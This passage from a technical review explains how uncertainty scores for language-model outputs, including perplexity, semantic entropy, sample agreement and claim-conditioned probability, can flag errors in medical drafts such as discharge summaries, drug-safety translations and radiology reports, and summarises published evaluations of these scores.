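| C, correct but less predictably worded | 0.93 | 0.93 | 1.075 | 0.93 |

A pharmacist who had time to read only the note with the highest perplexity would read note C. Note B would go out with ten times the right dose, even though the model's probabilities contained a clear warning.

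Using the lowest probability would pick out B here. But nearly every long real note contains an improbable token, and it is often a harmless choice of wording. Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) tested a similar idea in *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs*, using claims, which are short statements that a program extracts from a text. When they scored a text by its least certain claim instead of the average, the correlation between the score and the text's factual accuracy fell by 0.10 to 0.17 on average. They still suggest using the minimum for high-risk work, where catching a single unsupported claim matters more than estimating average accuracy.

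A third option is to give important words more weight. *GENUINE* (Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2025) trains a network on the grammatical structure of the output to learn which words determine whether an answer is valid. The training requires examples already marked as right or wrong.

### Agreement among samples

If the decoding rule includes some randomness, a model can write the same document several times. Details that the source clearly supports should appear in most versions, while invented details are more likely to vary. For an original output y and m further samples, a simple uncertainty score is

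U(y) = 1 − (1/m) Σ s(y, yⱼ)

where s measures how similar two texts are, from 0 to 1. It can count shared words or compare embeddings. Shared words are a poor guide in medicine, because "pneumothorax" and "no pneumothorax" differ by one short word and mean opposite things. A better measure is entailment, which is whether one text follows from another. Researchers train natural language inference models to estimate it.

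For long documents, Bouchard and colleagues split the original into claims and estimate how strongly each sample entails each claim. A claim's score is its average over the samples, and the document's score is the average over its claims. This avoids comparing whole documents, but the document's score can still be high when a claim is wrong. If 24 claims score 0.95 and a wrong dose scores 0.20, the document scores 0.92, which is higher than a correct document whose claims all score 0.90.

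### Semantic entropy

Semantic entropy, which Lorenz Kuhn, Yarin Gal and Sebastian Farquhar introduced in 2023, relies on entailment to group the samples. A program puts two samples in the same group if each entails the other, then computes the entropy over the groups:

SE = −Σ P(c) log₂ P(c)

Here P(c) is the probability of group c. Suppose a model translates one sentence of a safety report five times.

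| Sample | Translation | Group | Sequence probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | She took 50 mg once a day. | A | 0.20 |
| 2 | Once a day, she took 50 mg. | A | 0.10 |
| 3 | She took 50 mg once daily. | A | 0.06 |
| 4 | She took 50 mg twice a day. | B | 0.03 |
| 5 | She took 500 mg once a day. | C | 0.01 |

The simplest version counts samples. Group A has three of the five and the others have one each, so

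SE = −(0.6 log₂ 0.6 + 0.2 log₂ 0.2 + 0.2 log₂ 0.2) = 1.37 bits

The entropy would have been 2.32 bits if the program had treated all five wordings as different, and zero if all five had meant the same thing.

Another version weights the groups by sequence probability. The five probabilities add up to 0.40. Group A has 0.36 of that, or 90%, while groups B and C have 7.5% and 2.5%, so the entropy falls to 0.55 bits. The weighted version uses more information, but it needs access to token probabilities and again depends on output length.

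Semantic entropy works less well on whole documents. Two discharge summaries rarely entail each other, because one nearly always includes a detail that the other leaves out. Five samples could easily form five groups, and then every document would get the maximum score of 2.32 bits.

One method turns each claim into a question, has the model answer it several times and measures the disagreement among the answers. In tests by Bouchard and colleagues, the best scores from this method reached AUROCs of only 0.56 to 0.65 for finding false claims, against 0.67 to 0.79 for checking the claims directly against whole sampled responses. Some questions have several right answers, and disagreement is then weak evidence about whether the original claim was true. For example, the claim "Katherine Ryan was an actor" might become a question about her profession, to which "comedian" and "writer" are also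 correct answers.

### Stated confidence

Asking a model for its confidence requires no access to its probabilities and almost no extra computation. Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2025), in *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions*, compared this stated confidence with token probabilities. They gave nine models 2,522 multiple-choice questions in the style of the United States medical licensing examination, asked each model for an answer letter and a confidence from 0 to 100, and recorded the probability of the token for the chosen letter.

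The models nearly always stated high confidence. GPT-3.5 typically gave a confidence of 100, although it answered only about 60% of the questions correctly. Token probability separated right answers from wrong ones better than stated confidence did for every model, with AUROCs of 0.70 to 0.87 for token probability and 0.51 to 0.70 for stated confidence.

For GPT-4o, the best threshold for token probability rounded to 100%, so even a slight drop below certainty was a warning. The model was right on 98% of the questions above that threshold and 66% of those below it. These figures are somewhat optimistic because the researchers chose the threshold using the same questions. The test was also easy for token probabilities because each answer was a single letter, so the model could not spread its probability over different phrasings.

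*Uncertainty estimation in diagnosis generation from large language models* (Gao, Myers and colleagues, 2025) found that token probabilities predicted diagnoses no better than guessing. The researchers gave two open models, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-70B, the vital signs and laboratory results of 660 hospital patients. They asked whether each patient had sepsis, an irregular heartbeat or heart failure, and treated the probability of the token for "Yes" as the probability of the disease. The average AUROC was 0.50 with this method and 0.51 when they asked the models for a percentage instead. The token-based estimates all fell between 32.3% and 33.7%. A conventional classifier trained on the same patient data did better on all three conditions.

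The examination study tested whether token probability indicated that the model's own answer was right, while the hospital study tested whether it matched the risk of disease in real patients. Nothing in ordinary language-model training makes token probabilities match that risk, so a token probability of 0.95 for "sepsis" in a discharge summary does not mean that the patient has a 95% chance of having sepsis.

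### Choosing which documents people read

A whole-document score is most useful when people cannot read everything closely. A program ranks the documents by uncertainty and sends the most uncertain fraction to reviewers, which is called selective review or selective generation. The score's value depends on how many bad documents remain among those nobody reads.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 discharge summaries contain a serious error, and an uncertainty score has an AUROC of 0.80 for identifying them. The score's values for good and bad summaries follow bell curves of equal width. If reviewers catch every error in the summaries they read, the results are as follows.

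| Summaries people read | Bad ones found | Bad ones left unread | Bad share of the unread summaries | Bad ones left after a random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100 | 10.0% | 100 |
| 100 | 38 | 62 | 6.9% | 90 |
| 200 | 57 | 43 | 5.4% | 80 |
| 500 | 86 | 14 | 2.8% | 50 |

A selective review curve plots the remaining errors against the number of summaries read. It falls fastest at the start, where a little reading removes many errors, then flattens as each further error takes more reading to find. To find 95 of the 100 bad summaries, people would have to read about 700. A hospital could use this score to decide what to read first, but it would need a much better score to safely leave most summaries unread.

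The curve can also reveal a harmful score. In the GSK and Harvard system, average token entropy tended to be lower for bad translations, so reading the highest-entropy cases first would probably have found fewer of them than reading cases at random.

To compare scores without choosing a workload, Vashurin and colleagues use the prediction rejection ratio, or PRR. They plot the average quality of the outputs that remain as a program rejects more of the uncertain ones, and measure the area under this curve:

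PRR = (area for the score − area for random rejection) / (area for perfect rejection − area for random rejection)

A PRR of 1 means that rejecting outputs by their uncertainty score always removes the worst one remaining, 0 means that the score does no better than chance, and a negative value means that it does worse than chance. Unlike AUROC, PRR does not require classifying each output as good or bad, so it suits documents, which are often partly right.

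Ranking is enough for selective review, but a reviewer cannot tell from a perplexity of 1.06 how good a document is likely to be. Calibration converts the raw score into an expected quality, using documents that people have graded. One method divides the graded documents into bands by score and gives each band its average quality. This can change the order of documents, because a band with higher uncertainty may have a better average. Vashurin and colleagues recommend isotonic regression, which fits a curve that never reverses the ranking.

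### A test on radiology reports

*Semantic Consistency-Based Uncertainty Quantification for Factuality in Radiology Report Generation* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) applies sample agreement to both whole reports and single sentences. The main test used RaDialog, a model that writes reports from chest X-rays. RaDialog wrote an original report and ten random samples for each image in the test set of MIMIC-CXR, a public collection of X-rays with radiologists' reports.

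The report-level score compares the original with each sample using GREEN, a language model that grades radiology reports. GREEN counts the findings on which two reports match and six kinds of error, such as a false finding, a missing finding or a wrong location:

GREEN = matched findings / (matched findings + errors)

A report's uncertainty is the average of 1 − GREEN over the ten samples. If the original and one sample match on four findings and GREEN counts one error, that sample contributes 1 − 4/(4 + 1) = 0.2.

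The sentence-level score uses RadGraph, a program that extracts medical terms from a report and labels each one as a body part or as an observation that is present, absent or uncertain. The score is the share of the sentence's labelled terms that do not appear with the same label anywhere in a sample, averaged over all samples. For example, the sentence "No pleural effusion or pneumothorax is seen" means that there is no visible fluid around the lung and no visible collapsed lung. RadGraph might label "pleural" as a body part and both "effusion" and "pneumothorax" as absent. If a sample contains the first two terms with the same labels but reports a pneumothorax, one of the three terms does not match, so the sample contributes 0.33 to the average.

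Wang and colleagues then compared the generated reports with radiologists' reports. Report-level uncertainty had a correlation of −0.53 with factual quality, compared with −0.39 for shared words among the samples and −0.36 for length-normalised entropy. A negative correlation is desirable because it means more uncertain reports tend to be worse. However, GREEN supplied both the uncertainty score and the grade, so any quirk in GREEN could strengthen the correlation. With a different grade, RadCliQ, the gap was smaller, at −0.41 for report-level uncertainty and −0.37 for shared words.

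Rejecting the 20% of RaDialog's reports with the highest uncertainty raised the average GREEN grade from 0.29 to about 0.32, a relative gain of 10%. The relative gain on a second model was 9.2%. RaDialog's rejected reports must have averaged about 0.18, which shows that the score found worse reports, but the accepted ones were still far from safe to use unread.

The score also worked unevenly across diseases, which a hospital would miss if it looked only at the overall correlation. Its correlation with quality was −0.68 for X-rays with no abnormal finding but only −0.08 for those with a pneumothorax, which can need urgent treatment. Wang and colleagues suggest that the model had seen too few cases, since only about 1% of the training examples were positive.

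The main sentence-level result is that in 82.9% of RaDialog reports, the most uncertain sentence was also the least precise, meaning that the smallest share of its labelled terms matched the radiologist's report. This figure does not measure the share of errors the score caught or the share of flagged sentences that were wrong. Every report has a least precise sentence, even if all its sentences are good, and a report with several errors may contain other bad sentences that the test does not count.

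The researchers also used a scoring rule that guarantees a match for some sentences. When RadGraph could extract nothing from a sentence, they gave it the lowest possible precision and the highest possible uncertainty. They justify this by saying that such sentences usually refer to earlier examinations that do not exist. They do not report how much the rule contributes to the 82.9%.

Low uncertainty was much less informative. The least uncertain sentence was also the most precise in only 59.1% of reports. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to false statements that the model repeats consistently and suggest adding a separate fact check.

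Wang and colleagues also searched the reports for 43 pieces of text that commonly signal a reference to an earlier examination, a common invention in generated radiology reports. Radiologists often compare a new X-ray with an old one, and models trained on their reports learn to write phrases such as "in comparison with the study of". RaDialog has no basis for the comparison because it works from a single image. As the researchers rejected more of the uncertain reports, both the share of reports with such text and the average number of occurrences fell, while rejecting reports at random had no such effect.

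Automatically deleting uncertain sentences was less successful. Removing the most uncertain 13% of sentences raised RadGraph precision from 0.215 to 0.229, but lowered recall from 0.180 to 0.172 and slightly lowered the GREEN grade. Many sentences contain several findings, so deleting a sentence to remove an error can also remove correct findings, and the sentence score cannot detect such omissions.

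### Comparing the methods

No method is best for every kind of text. Vashurin and colleagues tested about 30 scores, using two open models for the tasks that needed token probabilities. They graded the outputs with AlignScore, a language model that compares a text with a reference. The PRRs below combine question answering, mathematics, translation and summarisation.

| Score | Outputs of 1–2 characters | 25–85 characters | 211–1,000 characters |
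|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | 0.71 | 0.57 | 0.26 |
| Perplexity | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.26 |
| Average token entropy | 0.68 | 0.47 | 0.17 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.44 |
| Shared words among samples | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| Entailment among samples | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.63 |

Token probabilities worked best on the shortest answers and much less well on the longest, while entailment among samples still worked well on the longest. Length may not fully explain this, because most of the longest outputs were probably mathematics. Reference answers to the school mathematics problems averaged 129 tokens, and no other task averaged more than 34. Even 1,000 characters is shorter than many discharge summaries.

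The separate results for summarisation were similar. Most scores based on token probabilities had a PRR near or below zero, and the methods that compared samples did best. In translation, the ranking depended on the grader. Entailment among samples did best under AlignScore, but no method clearly won under COMET, a standard measure of translation quality. Most distance scores of the kind used for incoming documents did poorly in all these tasks, so a score for detecting unusual text should not also be used to measure output quality.

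The 2026 comparison by Bouchard and colleagues covers newer models and longer outputs. They asked five models to write biographies from memory and measured how well each score correlated with the share of correct claims. Averaging the claims' entailment scores gave correlations of 0.56 to 0.73, while semantic entropy over whole biographies gave 0.31 to 0.47. Length-normalised sequence probability gave 0.47 for GPT-4o and 0.56 for its smaller version, but only 0.03 for both Gemini 2.5 models. On a second set of questions, about science and geography, the best correlations ranged from 0.37 to 0.62 and the ranking of the methods changed. None of these tasks supplied a source document, so the results may not apply to translation or summarisation.

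The near-zero result for Gemini may be related to reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before its final answer. Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth*, tested more than 50 models on tasks with exactly one right answer, such as multiplying matrices or predicting a program's output, so they could mark every part of a model's output without a human or machine judge. In pairs of models that differed only in whether they used reasoning, reasoning raised precision by 78% but lowered the AUROC of the confidence scores by 23%.

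Amit and colleagues scored only the tokens of the final answer. The drop probably occurs because a model often settles on an answer during its reasoning and then copies it out with near certainty, even when it is wrong. Better models may therefore make fewer errors, but these scores may make the remaining ones harder to detect. In the same tests, scores based on token probabilities still outperformed the models' stated confidence.

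Vashurin and colleagues found that, on multiple-choice questions, stated confidence beat the methods that compare samples, probably because one-letter answers leave little to compare. Stated confidence did worse on open questions, and they recommend it only for larger models.

*Uncertainty Estimation of Large Language Models in Medical Question Answering* (Wu, Yu and Zhou, 2024) reports an average AUROC of 0.53 for semantic entropy across three sets of medical questions, which is close to chance. The researchers attribute this to confident fabrication, which keeps entropy low. They used two Llama 2 models, and the smaller one answered only 30% of the licensing-style questions correctly. Bentegeac and colleagues found that token probabilities became more informative as models became more accurate, so the 2024 result probably understates how well semantic entropy works with current models.

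### Length bias

Text length can distort both an uncertainty score and the evaluation of that score. Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, prove that AUROC becomes systematically wrong when the score and the grader share a bias. Random grading errors only pull AUROC towards 0.5, but a shared bias can make a poor score look good.

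Suppose the reference answer to a question is "Paris". The model outputs "Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" are both correct. Many studies have graded answers with ROUGE-L, which measures the longest sequence of words shared with the reference, and counted anything below 0.5 as wrong. The short answer scores 1. The long one contains the whole reference, but only one of its six words matches, so it scores 0.29 and counts as an error.

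Sequence probability also favors short text. If every word is one token with a probability of 0.9, the short answer has a probability of 0.90 and the long one 0.53. The uncertainty score flags the long answer and the grader marks it wrong, so the test records a success, even though both measures have only detected that the answer was longer.

Santilli and colleagues tested eight uncertainty scores with seven graders on four models and four question sets. Changing the grader changed which uncertainty score ranked best. Answer length, in words or characters, doesn't directly measure correctness, but it competed well with real uncertainty scores under graders that compare words or embeddings. It ranked last when another language model did the grading. Language-model graders also agreed best with the researchers' own annotations of 450 answers.

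A language-model grader can introduce its own biases, especially if the same model also helps compute the uncertainty score. The radiology study carries this risk because it uses GREEN for both purposes. Santilli and colleagues advise checking any such grader against human judgements for each new task.

Length is harder to interpret in clinical documents because long texts have more places for errors. A patient with a complicated hospital stay needs a long summary, which may well deserve more attention. Teams can test whether a score improves on word count by ranking the same documents both ways and comparing the review curves. If the curves are about the same, word count is the better choice because it is easier to compute.

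### Sampling costs and access to probabilities

Token probabilities take almost no extra computation to record because the model already computes them. Sampling takes much more, since a hospital that drafts 1,000 summaries a day and takes five extra samples of each has to generate 6,000 a day. Bouchard and colleagues found negligible gains beyond five samples, while performance in the radiology study levelled off at seven.

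Comparing the samples adds more computation. In tests by Bouchard and colleagues, a typical biography had about 25 claims, so checking each against ten samples took 250 entailment comparisons. Splitting the samples into claims as well and comparing every pair would have taken 6,250, which they judged too computationally demanding. For radiology, Wang and colleagues estimated that using GPT-4 to check entailment would take 27 seconds per comparison and more than 11 minutes per report with five samples. Newer models are probably faster, but these delays explain why they chose GREEN and RadGraph, which need only one comparison per sample.

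Sampling works even when a provider returns only text. Measuring agreement among samples requires no probabilities, and neither does the version of semantic entropy that counts samples. Stated confidence could also be used in principle, although Wang and colleagues could not get usable estimates from RaDialog. Perplexity, sequence probability and average token entropy all require token probabilities. A separate open model can compute them, but Vashurin and colleagues argue that this biases the result because the second model would not have generated the same text.

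Access to token probabilities depends on the model, the service that runs it and the date. Bentegeac and colleagues had to leave out Claude and Gemini in 2024 because token probabilities were not available through their programming interfaces, as they were for OpenAI's GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o. In the 2026 comparison, Bouchard and colleagues could compute sequence probability for Gemini 2.5 and GPT-4o, but not for Llama 4, because the service they used did not return the probabilities. Llama 4's weights are public, so a hospital that ran the model on its own computers could record the probabilities itself.

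## Scoring words by the model's own probabilities

A score for each token avoids the averaging that can bury one wrong dose in a document score. Most such scores start from token entropy or from surprisal. Token entropy covers all the possible next tokens, whereas surprisal, or negative log-probability, depends only on the token that the model writes:

surprisal = −log₂ p(token)

A token with a probability of 0.5 has a surprisal of 1 bit, and one with a probability of 0.25 has 2 bits.

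### Doubt about wording and doubt about fact

Suppose a model is translating a Japanese safety report and has four options at each of two positions.

| Probability | "The rash …" | "The patient took … mg" |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | disappeared | 5 |
| 0.30 | resolved | 10 |
| 0.20 | cleared | 50 |
| 0.10 | vanished | 20 |

The probabilities are the same at both positions, so the entropy is too:

H = −(0.4 log₂ 0.4 + 0.3 log₂ 0.3 + 0.2 log₂ 0.2 + 0.1 log₂ 0.1) = 1.85 bits

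If the model writes the most probable token, the surprisal is 1.32 bits in both places. But all four verbs describe the same outcome, while at least three of the four doses must be wrong. Neither score distinguishes uncertainty about wording from uncertainty about fact. A reviewer who checks both words against the source wastes time on the verb but may catch an overdose by checking the number.

The two scores differ when the model writes a token other than the most probable one. If it writes "50", the surprisal rises to 2.32 bits, while the entropy stays at 1.85 because it is calculated from the probabilities of all the options before one is chosen. Entropy can also be high when the chosen token was quite probable. If a model gives one token a probability of 0.7 and spreads the rest evenly over 300 others, the entropy is 3.35 bits, but the surprisal of the most probable token is only 0.51.

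### From tokens to words

Language models often split drug names and medical terms into several tokens. To give reviewers a score for each word, a program has to combine the token scores, usually by taking their maximum, mean or sum. The choice can change which word it flags, as in this made-up example with surprisals in bits.

| Word | Token surprisals | Maximum | Mean | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
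| amlodipine | 3.0, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1 | 3.0 | 0.85 | 3.4 |
| 50 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| gastroenteritis | 0.9, 0.8, 0.8, 0.8, 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 4.0 |

A program that flags only the highest-scoring word would flag the drug if it scored each word by the maximum of its token surprisals, the dose if it used the mean, and the diagnosis if it used the sum. The sum is easy to interpret because it equals the surprisal of the whole word, but it grows with every extra token and so penalises long medical terms. The mean can hide one doubtful token among several predictable ones.

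Models often assign a lower probability to the start of a name than to the rest, which is usually easy to predict once the name has begun. *MALTO at SemEval-2025 Task 3* (Savelli, Koudounas and Giobergia, 2025) describes a model that wrongly placed the German town of Speichersdorf in the Black Forest. The paper's detector flagged "Black" but not "Forest", the obvious next word. Averaging the uncertainty scores over the name would have weakened the warning, whereas applying the maximum score to the whole name would have flagged both words.

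In *Fact-Checking the Output of Large Language Models via Token-Level Uncertainty Quantification*, Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues (2024) scored short factual claims and found in preliminary experiments that the highest token entropy in a claim worked noticeably better than the average. In *The First Token Knows*, Gabriel and Wang (2026) used only the entropy of the first meaningful token in an answer. On two sets of short factual questions, this matched or slightly beat comparing ten sampled answers. Gabriel and Wang caution that their method has limits on long texts and confident falsehoods, and a safety narrative can be long and contain confident falsehoods.

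### Shading the most uncertain tokens

Hakim and colleagues' program ranks the tokens within each translation by entropy and shades the most uncertain 10% in red, without using a set entropy threshold. The darkest shade marks the top 1%, a medium shade the next 4%, and the lightest shade the next 5%. A 400-token narrative would have 4 dark, 16 medium and 20 light tokens.

A narrative of that length gets 40 highlighted tokens whether it is flawless or bad. If 60 of its tokens are wrong, at least 20 of them will not be highlighted, however good the score is. The amount of red highlighting therefore does not show whether the document is reliable.

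Ranking within a text keeps the reviewer's workload predictable and avoids the need to calibrate a threshold. A fixed threshold could leave a clean document unshaded, but in this system it might well have shaded the better translations more heavily, because they tended to have higher entropy.

The team showed the highlighting on one translation, about a patient who regurgitated part of a dose of Rotarix, an oral rotavirus vaccine. They compared the shaded spans with the errors a reviewer had marked, but did not report how many errors the shading covered or missed, so this single example gives no estimate of recall or precision.

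### The reversed entropy result

In the larger test, Hakim and colleagues scored whole cases by averaging the token entropies in each reviewed translation. They then grouped the cases by the reviewers' answers to three questions: whether the translation was clinically accurate, whether it had a wrong drug name or wrong drug information, and whether it had an incorrect or missing adverse event or a wrong outcome. The answer groups were "yes", "no" and a mixed "yes/no", which the paper does not define.

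They compared the groups with Mann–Whitney tests, which check whether one group's values tend to rank above another's, and adjusted the p-values for nine comparisons. Three differences were significant.

| Reviewers' question | Groups compared | Group with higher entropy | Adjusted p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinically accurate? | Yes and no | Yes | 0.0031 |
| Clinically accurate? | Yes/no and no | Yes/no | 0.043 |
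| Wrong drug name or information? | Yes/no and no | No | 0.028 |

All three are in the wrong direction for a warning signal. The drug result is weaker than the accuracy result because the plain comparison of "yes" with "no" was not significant. No comparison based on adverse events was significant either.

A Mann–Whitney result can be converted into an AUROC, which, unlike a p-value, shows how large a difference is. If the main test compared the 73 accurate cases with the other 137, its p-value corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.35 for using high entropy to find inaccurate translations. An inaccurate translation would then have higher entropy than an accurate one only about one time in three. This figure is rough because some of the 137 cases were probably in the mixed group.

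Hakim and colleagues suggest that entropy could still be a useful, if subtle, signal. A company could in principle reverse the ranking and send the lowest-entropy cases to reviewers, which would turn the score of 0.35 into 0.65. That is still weak, and the reversal could be a quirk of this model or sample, so it would have to be confirmed on new translations before anyone relied on it.

They attribute the result to inappropriate confidence, meaning that the model is most confident where it is most likely to be wrong. This is plausible, since the model could have learned from its flawed training narratives to add or omit facts with high confidence.

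However, repetition could also make a worse translation look more certain on average, even if the model isn't confident about any of the wrong words. Suppose a narrative has 200 tokens with an average entropy of 0.8 bits, and the model then repeats 100 of them. Copied tokens are easy to predict, so they might average 0.1 bits, which would lower the overall average to 0.57. Reviewers did list repeated information among the frequent errors, and the Rotarix narrative states three times that the patient received the vaccine.

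Length could have a similar effect, because a single error counted against the whole narrative. If each sentence has a 5% chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error is 40% in a 10-sentence narrative and 79% in a 30-sentence one. Long narratives may also have lower average entropy, because they contain more standard phrases and give the model more preceding text to draw on.

A poor translation may also leave out details that are hard to predict, such as names, dates and doses. Replacing them with stock phrases such as "The outcome was unknown" lowers the model's average entropy. Differences among vaccines, general medicines and cancer drugs could strengthen the link between low entropy and errors if one group has both more standard wording and more errors.

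The paper does not test these alternatives, although the team could have done so with the same cases by removing repeated sentences, comparing narratives of similar length about the same type of product, and measuring the entropy of the wrong words. Low entropy in those words would support the team's explanation.

It would also count against the highlighting, but the reversed average alone does not. Suppose an inaccurate translation has 390 correct tokens at 0.3 bits and 10 wrong ones at 2 bits, for an average entropy of 0.34 bits. An accurate translation with 400 tokens at 0.6 bits has a higher average, so the document score wrongly rates it as less reliable. Yet shading the top 10% of tokens in the inaccurate translation would catch all 10 errors. The reversed average rules out using high average entropy as a warning in this system, but leaves open whether entropy can find errors within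 a document.

### Claim-conditioned probability

Entropy rises when probability is split between two synonyms, just as it does when probability is split between two different doses. Fadeeva and colleagues therefore separate uncertainty about which claim to make next, which words to use for it, and which fact to state. Only uncertainty about the fact suggests an error, so their score, claim-conditioned probability (CCP), tries to remove the other two kinds.

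For each word, a program takes up to ten of the model's most probable alternatives and substitutes them one at a time. A natural language inference model then compares each new version with the original. If the new version entails the original, the program treats the two words as having the same meaning. If it contradicts the original, the alternative states a different fact of the same type. If the relationship is neutral, the program assumes that the alternative would have started a different claim, and ignores it. The score is

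CCP(word) = Σ p(entailing) / [Σ p(entailing) + Σ p(contradicting)]

The chosen word counts as entailing itself. The table shows the formula applied to the earlier positions and to a sentence that could continue with a day or a drug.

| Text and chosen word | Alternatives | Entropy | CCP | Uncertainty, 1 − CCP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The rash **disappeared** (0.40) | resolved (0.30), cleared (0.20), vanished (0.10) | 1.85 bits | 1.00 | 0 |
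| The patient took **5** (0.40) mg | 10 (0.30), 50 (0.20), 20 (0.10) | 1.85 bits | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| He was discharged on **Monday** (0.45) | aspirin (0.30), warfarin (0.20), Tuesday (0.05) | 1.72 bits | 0.90 | 0.10 |

In the discharge example, only "Tuesday" contradicts "Monday", so the calculation is 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.05). Entropy is almost the same in all three rows, but CCP singles out the dose.

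To score a claim, the program multiplies the CCPs of its words and subtracts the product from 1. Function words such as "the" automatically get a CCP of 1. If a claim's score exceeds a threshold, the program highlights its words, except any that also belong to a claim judged reliable.

Fadeeva and colleagues tested claim-conditioned probability (CCP) on biographies of 100 famous people and labeled the claims with a fact-checking program that had access to Wikipedia. Across four models writing in English, CCP had AUROCs of 0.58 to 0.71, compared with 0.53 to 0.63 for the highest token entropy. In a biography of Madonna, CCP flagged a wrong number of Grammy awards, while a score based on plain probability flagged a correct claim instead.

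On 100 claims labelled by people, CCP scored 0.78, compared with 0.72 for the Wikipedia-based checker and 0.69 for token entropy. That sample is too small to show that CCP works better than looking facts up. CCP added only 8% to the running time, or 3% with a smaller inference model that worked about as well.

CCP may work less well for adverse events than for doses. Suppose a model writes "nausea" with a probability of 0.50, while "vomiting" has 0.40 and "dizziness" 0.10. A patient can have all three, so the inference model may classify the alternatives as neutral. CCP would then ignore them and give "nausea" a score of 1, even though the model's probability was split over which event the source reported. Fadeeva and colleagues recommend more careful testing of the inference model on other kinds of text, and a drug-safety team would need to do that before using CCP. CCP also cannot catch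 errors the model is confident in, since a wrong dose with a probability of 0.99 still gets a CCP of at least 0.99.

### Using the surrounding text

Other scores adjust each token's uncertainty using its context. Shifting Attention to Relevance, or SAR, multiplies a token's surprisal by how much removing the token changes the sentence's embedding. "Not" or a diagnosis should therefore get more weight than "the".

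Another method, Focus, adds surprisal and entropy after adjusting the probabilities for how common each word is. It scores only keywords, especially names, and carries uncertainty forward from earlier words:

score = own uncertainty + 0.9 × Σ (attention share × earlier token's score)

The attention share is the fraction of the model's attention that goes to the earlier token, so a word's score depends more on the uncertainty of the words the model relied on to produce it. This could help catch errors that follow from other errors. In another example from Savelli and colleagues, a model gave the boiling point of a brake fluid as "212°F (100°C)". Both figures were wrong, but the detector flagged only "212°F", since the Celsius figure is just a conversion. Suppose "212" has a score of 3.0, "100" has an uncertainty of 0.2 on its own, and 70% of the model's attention goes to "212" when it produces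 "100". Focus would give "100" a score of 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.7 × 3.0 = 2.09, high enough to stand out. But uncertainty in earlier words can also raise the score of a correct word and cause a false alarm.

A simpler method is a sliding window, which replaces each token's score with the average over that token and its neighbours, so that a run of uncertain tokens appears as one highlighted span. Averaging also suppresses isolated jumps, even important ones. With a three-token window, entropies of 1.6, 1.8 and 1.7 bits average 1.7, while a doubtful dose at 3.0 between two tokens at 0.1 averages only 1.07. A threshold of 1.5 would flag the run and miss the dose. Using the highest score in the window instead of the average would flag the dose, but also the tokens on either side. Fadeeva and colleagues did not test windows, so their results don't show how wide a window should be.

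### Names that look like errors

*Can Your Uncertainty Scores Detect Hallucinated Entity?* (Yeh, Kamachee and colleagues, 2025) introduces HalluEntity, a test set for comparing such scores within a text. It contains 157 biographies that ChatGPT wrote, split into 18,785 short units such as a date, a place or a phrase. The researchers took claims that an earlier project had labelled true or false, used GPT-4o to match those labels to the words in the biographies, and checked the results by hand. About 15% of the units were false.

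Each unit's score is the average of its token scores. The results below use probabilities from the open model Llama3-8B. Precision and recall are measured at the threshold that best balances the two.

| Score | AUROC | AUPRC | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surprisal | 0.57 | 0.17 | 18% | 74% |
| Token entropy | 0.57 | 0.18 | 17% | 86% |
| CCP | 0.57 | 0.25 | 15% | 100% |
| SAR | 0.67 | 0.27 | 26% | 51% |
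| Focus | 0.78 | 0.40 | 38% | 66% |

Surprisal and entropy barely beat guessing, which would give an AUPRC of about 0.15. At its best threshold, CCP flagged nearly everything. Focus was clearly better, but more than 60% of its flags were false alarms. Across 17 open models, the choice of score mattered more than the choice of model, and larger models rarely helped.

Many false alarms were on names. In a biography of the actress Taral Hicks, Focus highlighted "American" and the film title "A Bronx Tale", both correct. Yeh and colleagues conclude that surprisal and entropy often give informative words high uncertainty whether or not they are true. A name is hard to predict because many other names could have appeared in its place.

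Names and numbers deserve extra attention. In HalluEntity, numbers were false 36% of the time, and many types of name were false more than 30% of the time. But a program can highlight every name and number without computing any probabilities. An uncertainty score is worth adding only if it shows which of them are wrong, and these scores were weak at that.

SAR had the opposite problem and missed many false names. When "Santa Cruz" was false, removing either word hardly changed the sentence's embedding, so SAR gave both words little weight. It could miss a false two-word drug name for the same reason.

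Word position also made surprisal less reliable. In each sentence, 9% of the first six words were false, compared with 36% of the last six. Surprisal was higher at the start than at the end, so it gave more false alarms early and missed more errors late. Focus, which carries uncertainty from earlier words to later ones, missed fewer of the late errors but flagged more correct words there.

All the scores performed poorly when errors were rare, as errors should be in a usable medical draft. *HalluEntity* (2025), the journal version, reports that F1, which combines precision and recall, was only about 0.2 in biographies where fewer than 10% of the units were false. A score with an F1 of 0.2 might, for example, catch 60% of the false units, but only 12% of the units it flagged would be false.

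The test probably somewhat understates how well the scores would perform in a working system. ChatGPT wrote the biographies, but other models supplied the probabilities, which can bias the scores. Fadeeva and colleagues avoided this by scoring each model's text with its own probabilities. Averaging may also have weakened warnings concentrated on one token. CCP's low result is therefore compatible with its better result on whole claims, but it shows that the method's success may not carry over to highlighting single words.

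### Finding false spans in a shared task

In Mu-SHROOM, part of the SemEval-2025 research competition, teams had to mark the false spans in language models' answers to factual questions in 14 languages. The organisers measured overlap by dividing the number of characters that both the detector and the human annotators marked by the number that either marked. A detector that marks only "Black" when "Black Forest" is wrong scores 5/12, or 0.42. They also measured how well a detector's probabilities correlated with the annotators' judgements. Annotators often disagreed about which words to mark, which limits how well any detector can score.

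Savelli and colleagues entered a modified version of CCP in the English part. A larger, 32-billion-parameter model read the original answer and supplied the alternative words. Unlike Fadeeva and colleagues, they counted neutral alternatives as consistent with the original because this worked better on their validation data. They compared the score with a word-level version of CCP and two trivial rules.

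| Method | Overlap | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Mark nothing | 0.03 | 0 |
| Mark everything | 0.35 | 0 |
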